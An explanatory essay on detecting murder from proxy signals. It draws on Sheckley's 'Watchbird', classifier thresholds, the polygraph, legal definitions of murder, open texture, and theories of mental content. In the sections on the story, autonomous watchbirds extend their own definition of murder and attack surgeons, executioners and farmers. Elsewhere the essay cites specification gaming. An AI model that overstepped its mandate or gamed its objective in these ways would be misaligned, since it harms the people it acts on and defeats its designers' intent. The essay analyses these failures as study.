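# Teaching a machine to recognise a harm such as murder from proxy signals

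## A machine that detects murder by brain waves: the case and the terms

A harm detector is a system that takes in measurements and reports whether some harm is happening or about to happen. Examples include spam filters, fraud alarms, polygraphs and, more recently, software that screens the output of language models. Most of these systems don't measure the harm itself, and murder is an extreme case. Whether a killing is a murder depends on who killed whom, with what intention and in what circumstances, but a sensor registers only signals such as a heart rate, a movement or a voltage on the scalp. A machine for recognising murder therefore has to rely on something measurable that tends to accompany it, and its accuracy is limited by how reliably the two occur together.

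Machine-learning systems typically make this kind of substitution, using measurable proxies for things nobody can observe directly, as Suresh and Guttag point out in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021). For example, a lender uses a credit score to judge how creditworthy someone is.

### The watchbird

In *Watchbird*, Robert Sheckley (1953) imagined the same substitution being used to detect murder. The story, published in *Galaxy Science Fiction*, is useful because Sheckley described his machine in enough detail for a reader to find its faults, but it is not evidence about brains or machines.

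A police captain, half remembering the Sunday papers, explains the machine's origin. Criminologists studying murderers found that people about to commit murder give off an unusual brain wave and that their glands behave oddly. The criminologists built an apparatus that flashed when it picked up the wave, but it was too big to move, and murderers seldom came near it. A smaller version went into a few police stations and did little good, because the officers could not reach the crime in time. So engineers put the sensor into a flying machine, the watchbird, which homes in on the source of the signal and knocks the person down with an electric shock.

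Macintyre, the chief engineer at one of the seven companies that make watchbirds, lists five conditions in the circuits:

1. The purpose of the machine is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is violence by one living organism that injures another or puts an end to its functioning.
3. Chemical and electrical changes in the body give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms murder without showing those changes.
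5. The machine can find these others through data that fit the definition in condition 2.

Conditions 1 to 3 cover the routine work. Conditions 4 and 5 are for the "learning circuits", which let each bird learn more about murder and pass what it learns to all the others. Macintyre thinks the design is foolproof.

The case for the learning circuits rests on testimony from Gelsen, who runs Macintyre's company, that without them the watchbirds would stop an estimated 70 per cent of murders. Roger Greco, a hired killer, is an example of the other 30 per cent. He leans against a building with a pistol in his pocket, waiting for a man he does not know. The work neither excites nor sickens him, and he gives off neither the brain wave nor the secretion that the birds detect, so a bird that relied on these signs alone would fly past him. The bird in the story has learned from other cases what a murder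 looks like, and it strikes him three times, the last time fatally.

After that, the learning circuits extend the definition of murder to animals, cars and crops. Famine sets in and homicide rises by half. The manufacturers send up a second armed machine, the Hawk, which hunts watchbirds and by the last lines has found other living things to kill.

### The terms

The *target concept* is the category that the designers want the machine to recognise, here murder as Gelsen, the government and the police use the word. A *proxy signal* is something measurable that tends to accompany the target concept and that the designers use in its place. In the story, the proxy signals are the brain wave and the secretions. *Classification*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, mentions a real proxy signal, the irregular distribution of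 digits that often appears in fraudulent accounts. The *detector* is the system that takes in signals and determines whether the category applies. A watchbird combines a detector with a weapon, but the two are separable, and the criminologists' first apparatus was a detector that only flashed.

A *false alarm* occurs when the detector responds although the target concept does not apply, as when a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker at his job. A *miss* occurs when the concept applies but the detector does not respond. Greco would be a miss for any machine that relied on the bodily signs alone. Statisticians and doctors more often call these errors false positives and false negatives. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, a study of which injured patients physicians transfer, gives both sets of terms and adds "hit" and "correct rejection"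 for the right answers.

Gelsen's 70 per cent looks less impressive in these terms. It covers only hits and misses, and nobody at the meeting asks how many people with no thought of killing anyone give off the same wave from fright, rage or illness. Since a machine that shocked every passer-by would stop every murder, a high hit rate alone doesn't show that a machine can tell would-be murderers from other people.

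### Learning from labelled examples

Sheckley's criminologists found their brain wave by studying murderers, but he gives no further detail about the method. Engineers today would probably use a learning algorithm to find it. Barocas and his co-authors explain in the *Introduction* to their book that people recognise objects at a glance but cannot write out the full set of rules they use. Programmers therefore give the computer examples labelled with the answers and let it look for the pattern.

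In this procedure, called supervised learning, each training example pairs a list of measurements, x, with an answer, y, called the *label*. The measurements might be the strength of several brain rhythms and the levels of several hormones in one person on one occasion. The label is 1 if that person is about to commit murder and 0 otherwise. The algorithm uses a formula, r(x), to turn the measurements into a score, and adjusts the formula until the scores are close to the labels. Least squares, for instance, minimises the sum of the squared differences (r(x) − y)² over all the examples.

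The ideal score for a given set of readings would be the proportion of people with exactly those readings who are about to kill. Developers can't simply tabulate these proportions, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of measurements, and most combinations never appear in the data. The formula therefore has to generalise from people in the sample to people outside it. To check whether it does, developers hold some examples back. In Suresh and Guttag's loan-approval illustration, a team with 1,000 examples trains on 600, uses 100 to choose among candidate models, and keeps 300 for a final test.

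Only the labels connect this procedure to murder. If the criminologists had attached a 1 to everyone whom a court later convicted, the algorithm would learn to predict convictions, and the final test would measure how well it did so. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists decide what their models should predict, describes the same substitution in work on poverty. Models that estimate poverty from satellite images predict one existing measurement of poverty, though analysts often say that they are "predicting poverty". A high score against that measurement does not show whether the measurement was good.

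### The threshold

The formula returns a score, but a watchbird either strikes or does not, so the detector needs a *decision threshold*, a value t above which it responds. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go into the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. The higher threshold keeps more legitimate mail out of the spam folder but also lets more spam into the inbox.

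This trade-off is unavoidable as long as the two groups overlap. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains this with signal detection theory, a statistical model of how a decision maker sorts ambiguous cases. Patients who need a cancer referral look more worrying on average than those who do not, but some patients in one group look the same to the doctor as some in the other. Wherever the doctor sets the threshold for referral, lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms.

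The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example involving another detector that reads the body. Suppose that 10 spies work among 10,000 government employees, and that everyone takes a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Council thought this was better than real polygraphs could be expected to manage. If the examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they raise it until only 39 loyal employees fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass. False alarms far outnumber hits at both thresholds, partly because spies are so rare. In its chapter on the uses of the polygraph, the Council says that only a more accurate test would reduce both kinds of error at once.

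Where the threshold should be depends on how bad each error is. Barocas and his co-authors show in *Classification* that if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the detector should respond whenever the probability of the target is above one half. The same reasoning covers errors that are not equally bad. Let p be the probability that the person is about to commit murder, F the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a miss. Responding has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and holding back has an expected harm of pM, so the detector should respond when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed murder is 99 times as bad as shocking an innocent person, the threshold falls to 1 in 100. By its designers' own reckoning, the machine should then shock even people who are almost 99 per cent likely to be harmless. A watchbird must have such a threshold, since a relay trips when the readings match the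 patterns in its memory, but none of Sheckley's characters mentions who chose it.

### Where the detection and the concept come apart

To build such a detector, designers start with a concept and define it in words or numbers. They choose signals they expect to accompany it and collect labelled examples of those signals. An algorithm derives a rule from the examples, and the machine applies that rule to new people. Every step can introduce a difference between what the designers meant and what the machine detects, and errors from different steps may look alike from the outside.

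Suresh and Guttag describe two cases that show why adding data fixes some models but not others. A medical researcher trains a model to recognise heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. A colleague trains a model to pick laboratory technicians from their résumés, using ratings that people had given to candidates, and finds that it seldom recommends women. He adds many more women to the data, but the results don't change. The first model had too few examples of women who had heart attacks, while the second was trained on skewed ratings, and further ratings from the same source repeated the skew.

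A definition of murder can be wrong before anyone collects data. Condition 2 the slaughterhouse worker meets, so the bird that knocks him out has applied its instructions correctly. Macintyre realises too late that everybody had assumed the machines would understand the word as people do, and that the engineers should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen replies that they would first have to know just what murder is. Better sensors would only detect more slaughterhouse workers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a similar real case, in which the cost of patients' healthcare was used as a proxy for their need for it. Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. A model that forecast costs perfectly would still have understated their needs. A detailed health assessment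 could in principle have measured those needs, but according to the paper, true criminal behaviour is fundamentally unobservable. An intention to kill that nobody has yet acted on is surely no easier to observe.

An uninformative signal is a separate problem that a perfect definition would not fix. The polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, which can be affected by fear of being judged a liar or by anxiety about the test, even in truthful people. The Council concluded that this ambiguity lies in the measurements themselves and that further work on technique would bring only modest gains. Greco is the reverse case, a murderer who lacks the signal. If his readings match those of a man waiting for a bus, no algorithm can use them to tell the two men apart.

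The algorithm may learn the wrong rule even when the signal is informative and the definition is sound. Skewed labels are one cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every label a person assigns as a measurement that reflects both the property being labelled and the labeller's habits, situation and social surroundings. An accident in how the examples were collected can also cause this. Suppose the criminologists had recorded their murderers in prison and their ordinary people at a university. A rule that only distinguished prisoners from free people would fit those recordings very well, and it would also pass a test on held-back recordings from the same two places.

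Finally, a measure that worked well in testing can become unreliable once it is in use. The Council found that polygraph tests about a specific incident do much better than chance among people untrained in countermeasures, but people can deliberately alter every response the instrument records. A murderer who had read about watchbirds would have good reason to practise Greco's calm. Goodhart's law is the name for this tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it or makes it a target. Machines can produce a similar failure without any intent to cheat. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its title for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses the outcome its designers wanted.

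Acting on a detection also makes it harder to check. Barocas and his co-authors note in the same chapter that the standard theory of classification assumes that acting on a prediction cannot change the outcome, but a watchbird is built to change it. The first person a bird strikes in the story is a panicked thief named Dinelli, who is pointing a gun at a grocer. His gun goes off as he falls, and the shot hits a breakfast-food display. He was very probably about to shoot the grocer, but the shock prevented the one event that could have settled whether he would. The bird stores the case as new information about murder.

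## What murder means, and what makes a detection a mistake

A killing is murder only when several facts hold at once, and most of them lie outside the killer's body. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a pattern for state legislatures, separates these facts. Under section 210.1, which Open Casebook's *Homicide* reproduces, a person commits criminal homicide by purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently causing the death of another human being. Under section 210.2, the homicide is murder if the killer acted purposely or knowingly, or with a recklessness that shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. *Criminal Homicide*, a commentary on the Code, adds that the killing must be unjustified and unexcused.

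Murder has five elements: a human victim, a death, a causal link between the act and the death, a particular state of mind, and the absence of any justification or lawful authority. A detector that measures signals from the killer's body can detect an element only if that element leaves a trace in the body or regularly accompanies something that does.

### The legal elements

Whether the victim is human is a fact about the victim, and the killer has at most a belief about it. A hunter who fires at a shape in the undergrowth, believing it is a deer, is in the same bodily state whether the shape is a deer or another hunter.

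The death comes after the act, sometimes long after. The common law counted a killing as homicide only if the victim died within a year and a day, but the Code has no such limit. If a man stabs his neighbour, who dies of the wound 400 days later, this can be murder under the Code but could not be at common law. If a surgeon had saved the neighbour, the stabbing would have been at most an attempt. Nothing in the attacker's body at the moment of the stabbing distinguishes these outcomes, so strictly speaking no machine can detect a murder in advance. One of Sheckley's policemen raises this problem when he asks how the killings that watchbirds prevent can be crimes if nobody has committed them.

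Only part of what causes the death happens in the attacker's body. The attacker's arm moves the knife, but the death also depends on the wound and perhaps on hospital treatment, and a court may have to decide whether the wound or a doctor's blunder killed the patient.

The state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, is the only element of murder that exists in the killer at the time of the act, and it can take several forms. A man who bombs an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo may not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they will, and that knowledge is enough under the Code. Someone who fires into a passing train for amusement may neither want nor expect a death, yet a jury could convict him of murder for his extreme indifference. The older common-law definition of murder was the unlawful killing of another human being with "malice aforethought". According to the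 Code's official commentary, reprinted in another homicide chapter from Open Casebook, judges came to use that phrase for several different mental states. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, murder can also include purposely or knowingly causing a serious injury that then results in death. A brain scan that could detect the wish to kill would therefore still miss several kinds of murderer.

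Strong emotion can reduce a killing from murder to manslaughter. Where provocation is at issue, a New Jersey jury can convict of murder only if it also finds that the defendant did not act in the heat of passion after a reasonable provocation. A machine that detects the outpouring of certain glands would presumably respond strongly to a man who kills in a provoked rage, but hardly at all to Greco, the calm hired killer, who is a murderer by any of these definitions.

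Whether a killing is justified depends largely on its circumstances. Broadly, the Code permits a person to use deadly force if he believes that he needs it at once to protect himself from death or serious injury. That belief is in his head, but whether anyone was attacking him, and whether he was reckless to think so, depend on facts outside it. If a robber and a shopkeeper shoot at each other across a counter, both may be frightened and both may intend to kill, so fear and intent alone may not show who was justified. Lawful authority depends even less on the state of the person's body, since it can rest on something like a court's judgment.

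At best, a bodily detector picks up the state of mind that murder requires, and its detection is correct only if the other elements are present too. They usually are when someone kills in a dark alley, but a judicial execution lacks one of them because the killing is lawful.

### Six cases for the watchbird's definition

Macintyre's second condition is violence that injures another living organism or stops its functions. It does not require a human victim, a death or any state of mind, and it does not mention law.

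| Case | Macintyre's definition | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon makes the first cut | Fits, since he breaks living tissue | No homicide, since nobody has died |
| An executioner throws the switch | Fits | Not murder, since a court has authorised the killing |
| A butcher kills a steer | Fits | No homicide, since the victim is not human |
| A soldier shoots an enemy in battle | Fits | Not murder if the law of war permits it |
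| A poisoner puts arsenic in a rival's sugar | Doubtful, since there is no obvious violence | Murder if the rival dies |
| A parent withholds food from a child | Does not fit, since there is no act | Murder if the child dies and the parent meant or knew it |

The definition is too wide because it also covers surgeons, executioners, butchers and soldiers. In the story, a watchbird drives a surgeon away from the operating table and stands guard while the patient dies. Another gets into a prison and knocks down the warden and two guards who are trying to carry out an execution. Explaining the law to the bird would have made no difference, because nothing in its conditions refers to law.

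The executioner is the hardest of these cases for a sensor. He deliberately kills a human being, so only the court's order separates him from a hired killer. He may be as calm as Greco. The soldier's case can change within a minute. If the enemy surrenders and the soldier shoots him anyway, the killing can be murder, although the soldier's movement and intention are the same as before.

The definition is too narrow for the parent and perhaps for the poisoner. The condition's phrase "otherwise stopping the functions" arguably covers poison, but a bird that looked for violence would detect only someone stirring a sugar bowl, possibly days before the death. The parent does nothing at all. The extracts in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* show that the Code deals with this by defining an omission as a failure to act and by letting "acted" include "omitted to act" where relevant. An omission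 generally counts only where the law imposes a duty to act. If a parent and a lodger both sit in the kitchen while a child starves, the parent may be guilty of murder and the lodger of nothing. The watchbirds do not respond to starvation, because it is an omission, and cattle starve in their pens beside Chicago's idle slaughterhouses.

Some of these faults look easy to fix. Replacing "living organism" with "human being" would exclude butchery, and requiring intention would exclude accidents. Adding "without lawful authority" would exclude executions, but the bird would then need information about court orders. That change would improve the definition but make it depend less on what the bird can sense.

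### Open texture

A list of things that look like murder but are not may be impossible to finish, though Macintyre thinks it is all the birds need. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, traces this doubt to Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 paper (reprinted as Waismann 1968, *Verifiability*). Shapiro and Roberts, in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote the paper's example of an animal that passes every ordinary test for being a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. English speakers have no rule that settles whether it is still a cat, because they have never needed one.

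Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Pink" is vague in everyday use, and a more exact rule would help. "Gold" is not vague, but some unforeseen substance could make people unsure whether to apply the word, and more exact rules would cover only the substances that their writers had thought of. As Margalit summarises the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how a term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can envisage them all.

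H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into legal theory. His best-known example, from a slightly earlier article, Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, is a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that rules have a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones around it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses a counterexample by Lon Fuller, in which residents want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the people who made the rule probably didn't want to exclude a monument. Fuller inferred that the wording of a rule never determines a legal outcome by itself. That seems too strong, since nobody has to consider the park rule's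 purpose to know that it stops a family from driving across the grass. But the truck is a good reason to expect exceptions among the clear cases of a category as well as the borderline ones.

The same thing happens with murder. An exception for surgery would also protect a surgeon who kills a rival on the operating table. If the engineers limit it to operations meant to benefit the patient, it is unclear whether it covers surgeons who separate conjoined twins knowing that one will die. An exception for soldiers needs definitions of "enemy" and "surrender". It is even uncertain whether "human being" covers a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working while a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Each exception contains words with an open texture of their own. Legislators can close a particular gap by decree, as the year-and-a-day limit did for delayed deaths, but that limit did not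 resolve the other uncertainties.

Learning from earlier decisions does not complete the list either. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) describes the kind of judge that critics of this approach have in mind. He notices that every vehicle in past cases was used on land, had four wheels and could carry a person. If he uses those features to decide what a ban on vehicles in the park covers, it will exclude wheelchairs but allow helicopters to land, even though other tests would have fitted the past cases equally well.

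In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), Ben-Yami objects that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction matters for a detector because a better sensor can supply only missing facts. It might show a watchbird whether a pistol is loaded, but it will not help with the conjoined twins if the watchbird already has every fact about them and lacks a rule for what counts as murder.

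Courts can still apply open terms, and they convict people of murder without a complete definition of it. They judge each case after the event and hear argument from both sides. In an example from another Pomona College handout, a judge has to decide about the wheelchair in front of him even if neither the statute nor any past decision mentions wheelchairs. The drafters of the Code counted on this kind of judgement. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes their comment that they could not clarify any further how extreme recklessness must be to count as murder. They left that question to the trier of fact, usually the jury.

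This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from open texture that "murder" has no definite meaning, since many killings are nowhere near the penumbra. It helps the makers of watchbirds much less, because a bird has to respond within seconds using only what is already in its circuits, and nobody can appeal against the shock. The criminologists' first apparatus only flashed, which left the hard cases for a person to decide.

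### Disagreement about the category

People who disagree about whether a killing was murder may be disagreeing about the facts or about what counts as murder. Suppose a householder fires down a dark staircase and kills a man. If two witnesses disagree about whether the man was holding a knife, one of them is wrong, and a photograph could show which. But two jurors who agree about everything that happened might still disagree about whether firing blindly showed extreme indifference to life, and a photograph couldn't settle that disagreement.

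Collecting more labels can correct labellers' slips, but it can't settle a disagreement about what murder means. Suppose nine people label each case, and each independently makes a slip one time in ten. A majority vote will then be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. Voting works here because all nine are trying to judge the same thing. Now suppose the case is the killing of a steer, and three of the nine believe that killing animals is murder. Asking more people will give a better estimate of how common that belief is, but the average label of 0.33 doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that the steer was murdered.

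Some people do believe this, and "meat is murder" is a familiar slogan. They can believe it without being wrong about any fact the butcher knows. When Gelsen asks why the birds should stop a fisherman, Macintyre replies that fish are living organisms and "We just don't think that killing them is murder." His "we" excludes everyone who does think so. Under the definition that Gelsen and the government share, a bird that attacks a slaughterhouse worker has raised a false alarm. If killing animals is murder, the attack is a correct detection, and every bird that ignored a slaughterhouse earlier had missed a murder.

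No agreed target exists for such cases, so designers have to choose one. They could adopt the Code's definition, which requires a human victim, and count errors against it. Someone who rejects their choice has no reason to accept the resulting error rate, even if the designers measured it carefully. But the choice need not be arbitrary, because a government that sends out armed machines has good reason to follow the law, which citizens can at least argue over and change.

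It may not be obvious why the designers' choice should be the standard. The watchbirds are quite reliable at detecting damage to organisms, so one could say that a bird that responds to a surgeon has correctly detected damage and made no error. Philosophers of mind have debated this question for decades, often using the example of a frog.

### The frog and the disjunction problem

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerves of frogs. They put a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye and used a magnet to move small objects across its inner surface. Fibres that they called convexity detectors responded when a small dark object moved into view, but not when the general lighting changed or a long straight edge went past. These fibres also did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph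 of flowers and grass in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but a frog will leap at any object of about the right size that moves like an insect or a worm, including a dangled bit of meat. It will also starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move. Whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake depends on what its internal signal stands for, which philosophers call the signal's *content*. The frog is wrong if the content is "fly" or "food", but not if it is "small dark moving thing".

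The simplest theory is that a signal stands for whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this could not work. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If a belief of that type stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "cat or small fox", and Joan is right. Every apparent error just adds another item to the list of causes, so nothing counts as an error. This is called the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". On the same theory, a watchbird's alarm could never be wrong, because it would stand for "murderer or surgeon or butcher or man switching off his car".

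Many attempts to solve the problem appeal to function. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors can say that it has failed. Similarly, a signal whose function is to indicate a fly can occur when there is no fly. These theories are called *teleological*, and in most of them a thing's function is whatever natural selection or learning favoured it for doing.

Fodor doubted that a frog's evolutionary history could settle what its detector is for. If a pond's flies were its only small dark moving things, snapping at flies would be exactly as useful to the frog as snapping at small dark moving things, so the history would not show which of the two the detector is for.

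### Dretske, Millikan and Neander

Fred Dretske held that a signal represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In his sense, a signal indicates a condition only if, given suitable background conditions, it never occurs without that condition. Error is possible because a signal can fail to perform its function, even though indication itself can't be false. The main difficulty, which Dretske himself raised, is deciding what a signal's function is. Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into oxygen-free sediment. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The tiny magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution seems to have favoured both functions.

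Dretske answered that a creature's signals have a definite content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. The signals could not then stand for a fixed list of cues. Critics object that this seems to rule out inborn perception, and they disagree about whether learning would solve the problem. The watchbirds are a reason to think it would not. Their learning circuits can go on learning new signs of murder indefinitely, as they did with Greco, but that does not settle whether they are detecting murder or the stopping of an organism's functions.

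Ruth Millikan gives more weight to the part of the animal that uses the signal. In the frog, this is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. It fed the frog's ancestors when the signal coincided with food, so on her theory the signal means "food here" and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. Paul Pietroski objects with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

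Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means "no snorf here", even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf. Pietroski finds this implausible, because a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the implication and replies that a signal can represent a property that does not cause it, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent anything as nutritious.

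Karen Neander argued that evolution can favour only sensitivities that animals have. A frog's eye doesn't respond to nutritional value itself, so its signal means something like "small, dark and moving". This fits the way scientists explain frog vision, but it seems to leave too little room for error, because a healthy frog that swallows a pellet has represented it correctly. Neander could reply that her theory still allows some mistakes, such as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

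Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the disjunction problem. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on The Brains Blog, describes a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University. They took it as accepted wisdom that nobody had properly solved the problem, while the post's author thought that Dretske, Millikan, Fodor and others had made important progress.

### Detectors with designers

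A built detector is an easier case than a frog. Teleological theorists usually avoid appealing to anyone's intentions because they are trying to explain how there can be intentions at all, but that restriction does not apply to artefacts. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that we may say a trackpad's function is to move the cursor because its designer or user intended it to. Nicholas Shea, who has developed a more recent theory of this kind, also allows representation to rest on functions that come from design.

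The watchbird's designers built it to stop murder, so it makes an error when it attacks a surgeon, even if it detects scalpels reliably. Whether a detection is an error depends on the detector's purpose, not its wiring. Suppose a factory sells two identical sensors, one to a hospital to monitor staff stress and the other to the police to detect murderers. If both respond to the same nervous surgeon, only the police have a false alarm, because the hospital bought its sensor to detect stress.

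The theories of Neander and Millikan are still useful for describing what went wrong. In Neander's terms, the original sensor represents the brain wave, because that is what it responds to. In Millikan's terms, the signal represents someone being about to commit murder, because the weapon uses the signal and its shock does its job only in that case. The alarm can therefore detect the wave correctly when no one is about to commit murder. Engineers need to know whether the sensor misread the wave or the wave was a poor sign of murder, because recalibration helps only with the first problem.

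Designers' intentions can conflict. Macintyre and his colleagues intended the birds to stop murder and to follow condition 2. The bird in the slaughterhouse meets the second intention but fails the first. Stopping murder should take priority, since the engineers wrote condition 2 to serve that purpose.

Developers design a detector, but training also selects its settings by keeping those that best match the labelled examples. A teleological theorist could therefore argue that the detector's function is to match labels, whatever its developers intended. If the labels record convictions, that function differs from the developers' purpose whenever someone was wrongly convicted or the police never solved a murder. The developers' purpose is the better standard for judging errors, because they chose the labels as a means of detecting murder.

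The designers' purpose can settle only the cases that their concept of murder covers. Gelsen's engineers would surely have said, if asked, that an ordinary operation is not murder, but they may have had no view about separating conjoined twins. A watchbird that stops such a separation has produced neither a hit nor a false alarm until someone with the authority to decide has ruled on whether it is murder.

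## What bodily and brain signals reveal about a killing

No sensor measures a killer's state of mind directly. A cuff measures blood pressure, and an electrode measures voltage on the scalp. Detecting murder from such a reading takes at least three inferences. The reading must indicate a condition such as arousal (the body's alertness under stress or excitement) or recognition of something seen before, the condition must indicate an intention to kill, and the intention must lead to a killing that counts as murder.

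Suppose a watchbird detects a pulse of 140 in a man outside a bank. He is probably emotionally aroused, though he may just have been running. Arousal is much weaker evidence that he means to hurt anyone, because he could be late for an interview or afraid of the watchbird. Even if he does mean to shoot somebody, it may not be murder, because he could be a guard who has just seen a robber aim at a cashier.

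### Proxy hopping

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, call this kind of chain "proxy hopping". A model infers one thing from the data, then treats that inference as data for the next. Their example is a system that Olsen and Torresen described in 2016. Volunteers installed a phone app that recorded acceleration while they walked, ran or jumped, and an algorithm learned to recognise the type of movement from these recordings. The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire about their emotional state, which let the system learn to infer emotion from movement. Each hop needs its own labelled examples. Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn that measurement errors may compound, since an error at one hop undermines every inference after it.

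The correlation between a signal and murder can weaken quickly when several steps separate them. As an invented example, suppose a brain wave has a correlation of 0.7 with arousal, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Arousal has the same correlation with the intention to kill, and so does intention with murder. If the relationships are linear and each step depends only on the one before, the correlations multiply, and the wave's correlation with murder is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so each link accounts for 49 per cent, but the whole chain accounts for only about 12 per cent.

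The result can be worse if the steps do not depend on each other so neatly. When A has a correlation of 0.7 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.7 with C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.02 to 1. One study could show that a brain wave tracks arousal and another that arousal tracks violence, yet the wave might still be unrelated to violence, because it could track only the harmless part of arousal. Researchers have to test the link between the wave and violence directly. That is very hard to do for murder, since they cannot record brain signals from people who are about to kill and let the killing happen.

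### Pretend killings

Researchers have come closest by measuring people as they act out a killing. For *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues recruited 108 people aged 18 to 35 for a study of "pretend actions". A male research assistant played the victim. One group of participants hit his shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand at the end of his sleeve with a rock, fired a heavy replica handgun in his face and drew a rubber knife across his throat. Finally, they smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. Before each action, the experimenter told the participant that it was pretend and would harm nobody. The participant then held the hammer or the gun for a minute while thinking about the action to come.

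The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which is how much the body's blood vessels resist the flow of blood. It rises when the vessels narrow, and earlier research had linked such rises to negative stress. The researchers calculated it by dividing average blood pressure by the amount of blood the heart pumps and multiplying by 80. One comparison group watched somebody else perform the same five actions. The other made similar movements that looked harmless, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

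In the minute before an action, resistance averaged 75 units above its resting level in people about to perform the pretend harm, 34 in those about to watch and 29 in those about to do something harmless. The difference was already there in the first minute of contemplation, before anyone had done or seen anything, when the averages were about 90, 31 and 30.

Every one of these responses would be a false alarm for a murder detector, because nobody was in danger. The participants knew this, and Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the look and feel of a harmful action even when they do not expect anyone to suffer. People who watched responded less strongly than people who acted, which concern for a victim alone would not explain. A detector that relied on this signal would presumably also respond to an actor rehearsing a murder scene.

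It would not even be good at picking out the pretend killers. Before the action, the readings had a standard deviation of 73 units among both performers and watchers, so the 41-unit gap between their averages was little more than half a standard deviation. If the readings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen performer's reading would be higher than a randomly chosen watcher's about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The gap between performers and the harmless-action group was wider after the action than before it, but readings taken afterwards are too late to help a machine prevent the action. The study also lost the physiological readings of 33 participants to equipment failures and other problems, which makes all the averages less certain.

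The signal may also be strongest in the people most reluctant to hurt anyone, so a machine that looked for it might pick out the wrong people. After the pretend actions, participants considered five moral dilemmas, such as whether to smother their own crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding the family. Those whose vascular resistance had risen most were less willing to harm one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people). In a separate experiment, Cushman and colleagues measured resistance while people counted backwards in sevens, a task unrelated to harm. People with larger rises again gave a lower rating to pushing somebody off a sinking lifeboat, although there was no relationship when they had to answer yes or no. These correlations are modest, and the dilemmas were imaginary.

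### Calm killers

If narrowed blood vessels reflect an aversion to actions that look harmful, killings that do not look harmful may produce no signal. Cushman and colleagues suggest this, though they did not test it. Signing an order for torture or pressing a button that releases a bomb has known consequences for other people, but the movements are ordinary and not associated with a victim's distress. The same would apply to a poisoner stirring arsenic into a sugar bowl, because stirring is an everyday movement.

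Some killers may also lack the aversion altogether. Cushman and colleagues cite James Blair's argument that psychopaths do, and Sheckley's Greco, who feels neither excitement nor disgust at his work, would fit that description. Practice might remove the aversion too. People showed no sign of getting used to the pretend killings, as their responses to later actions did not differ significantly from those to earlier ones. But five pretend actions in one session are very weak evidence about a man who has killed for a living for ten years.

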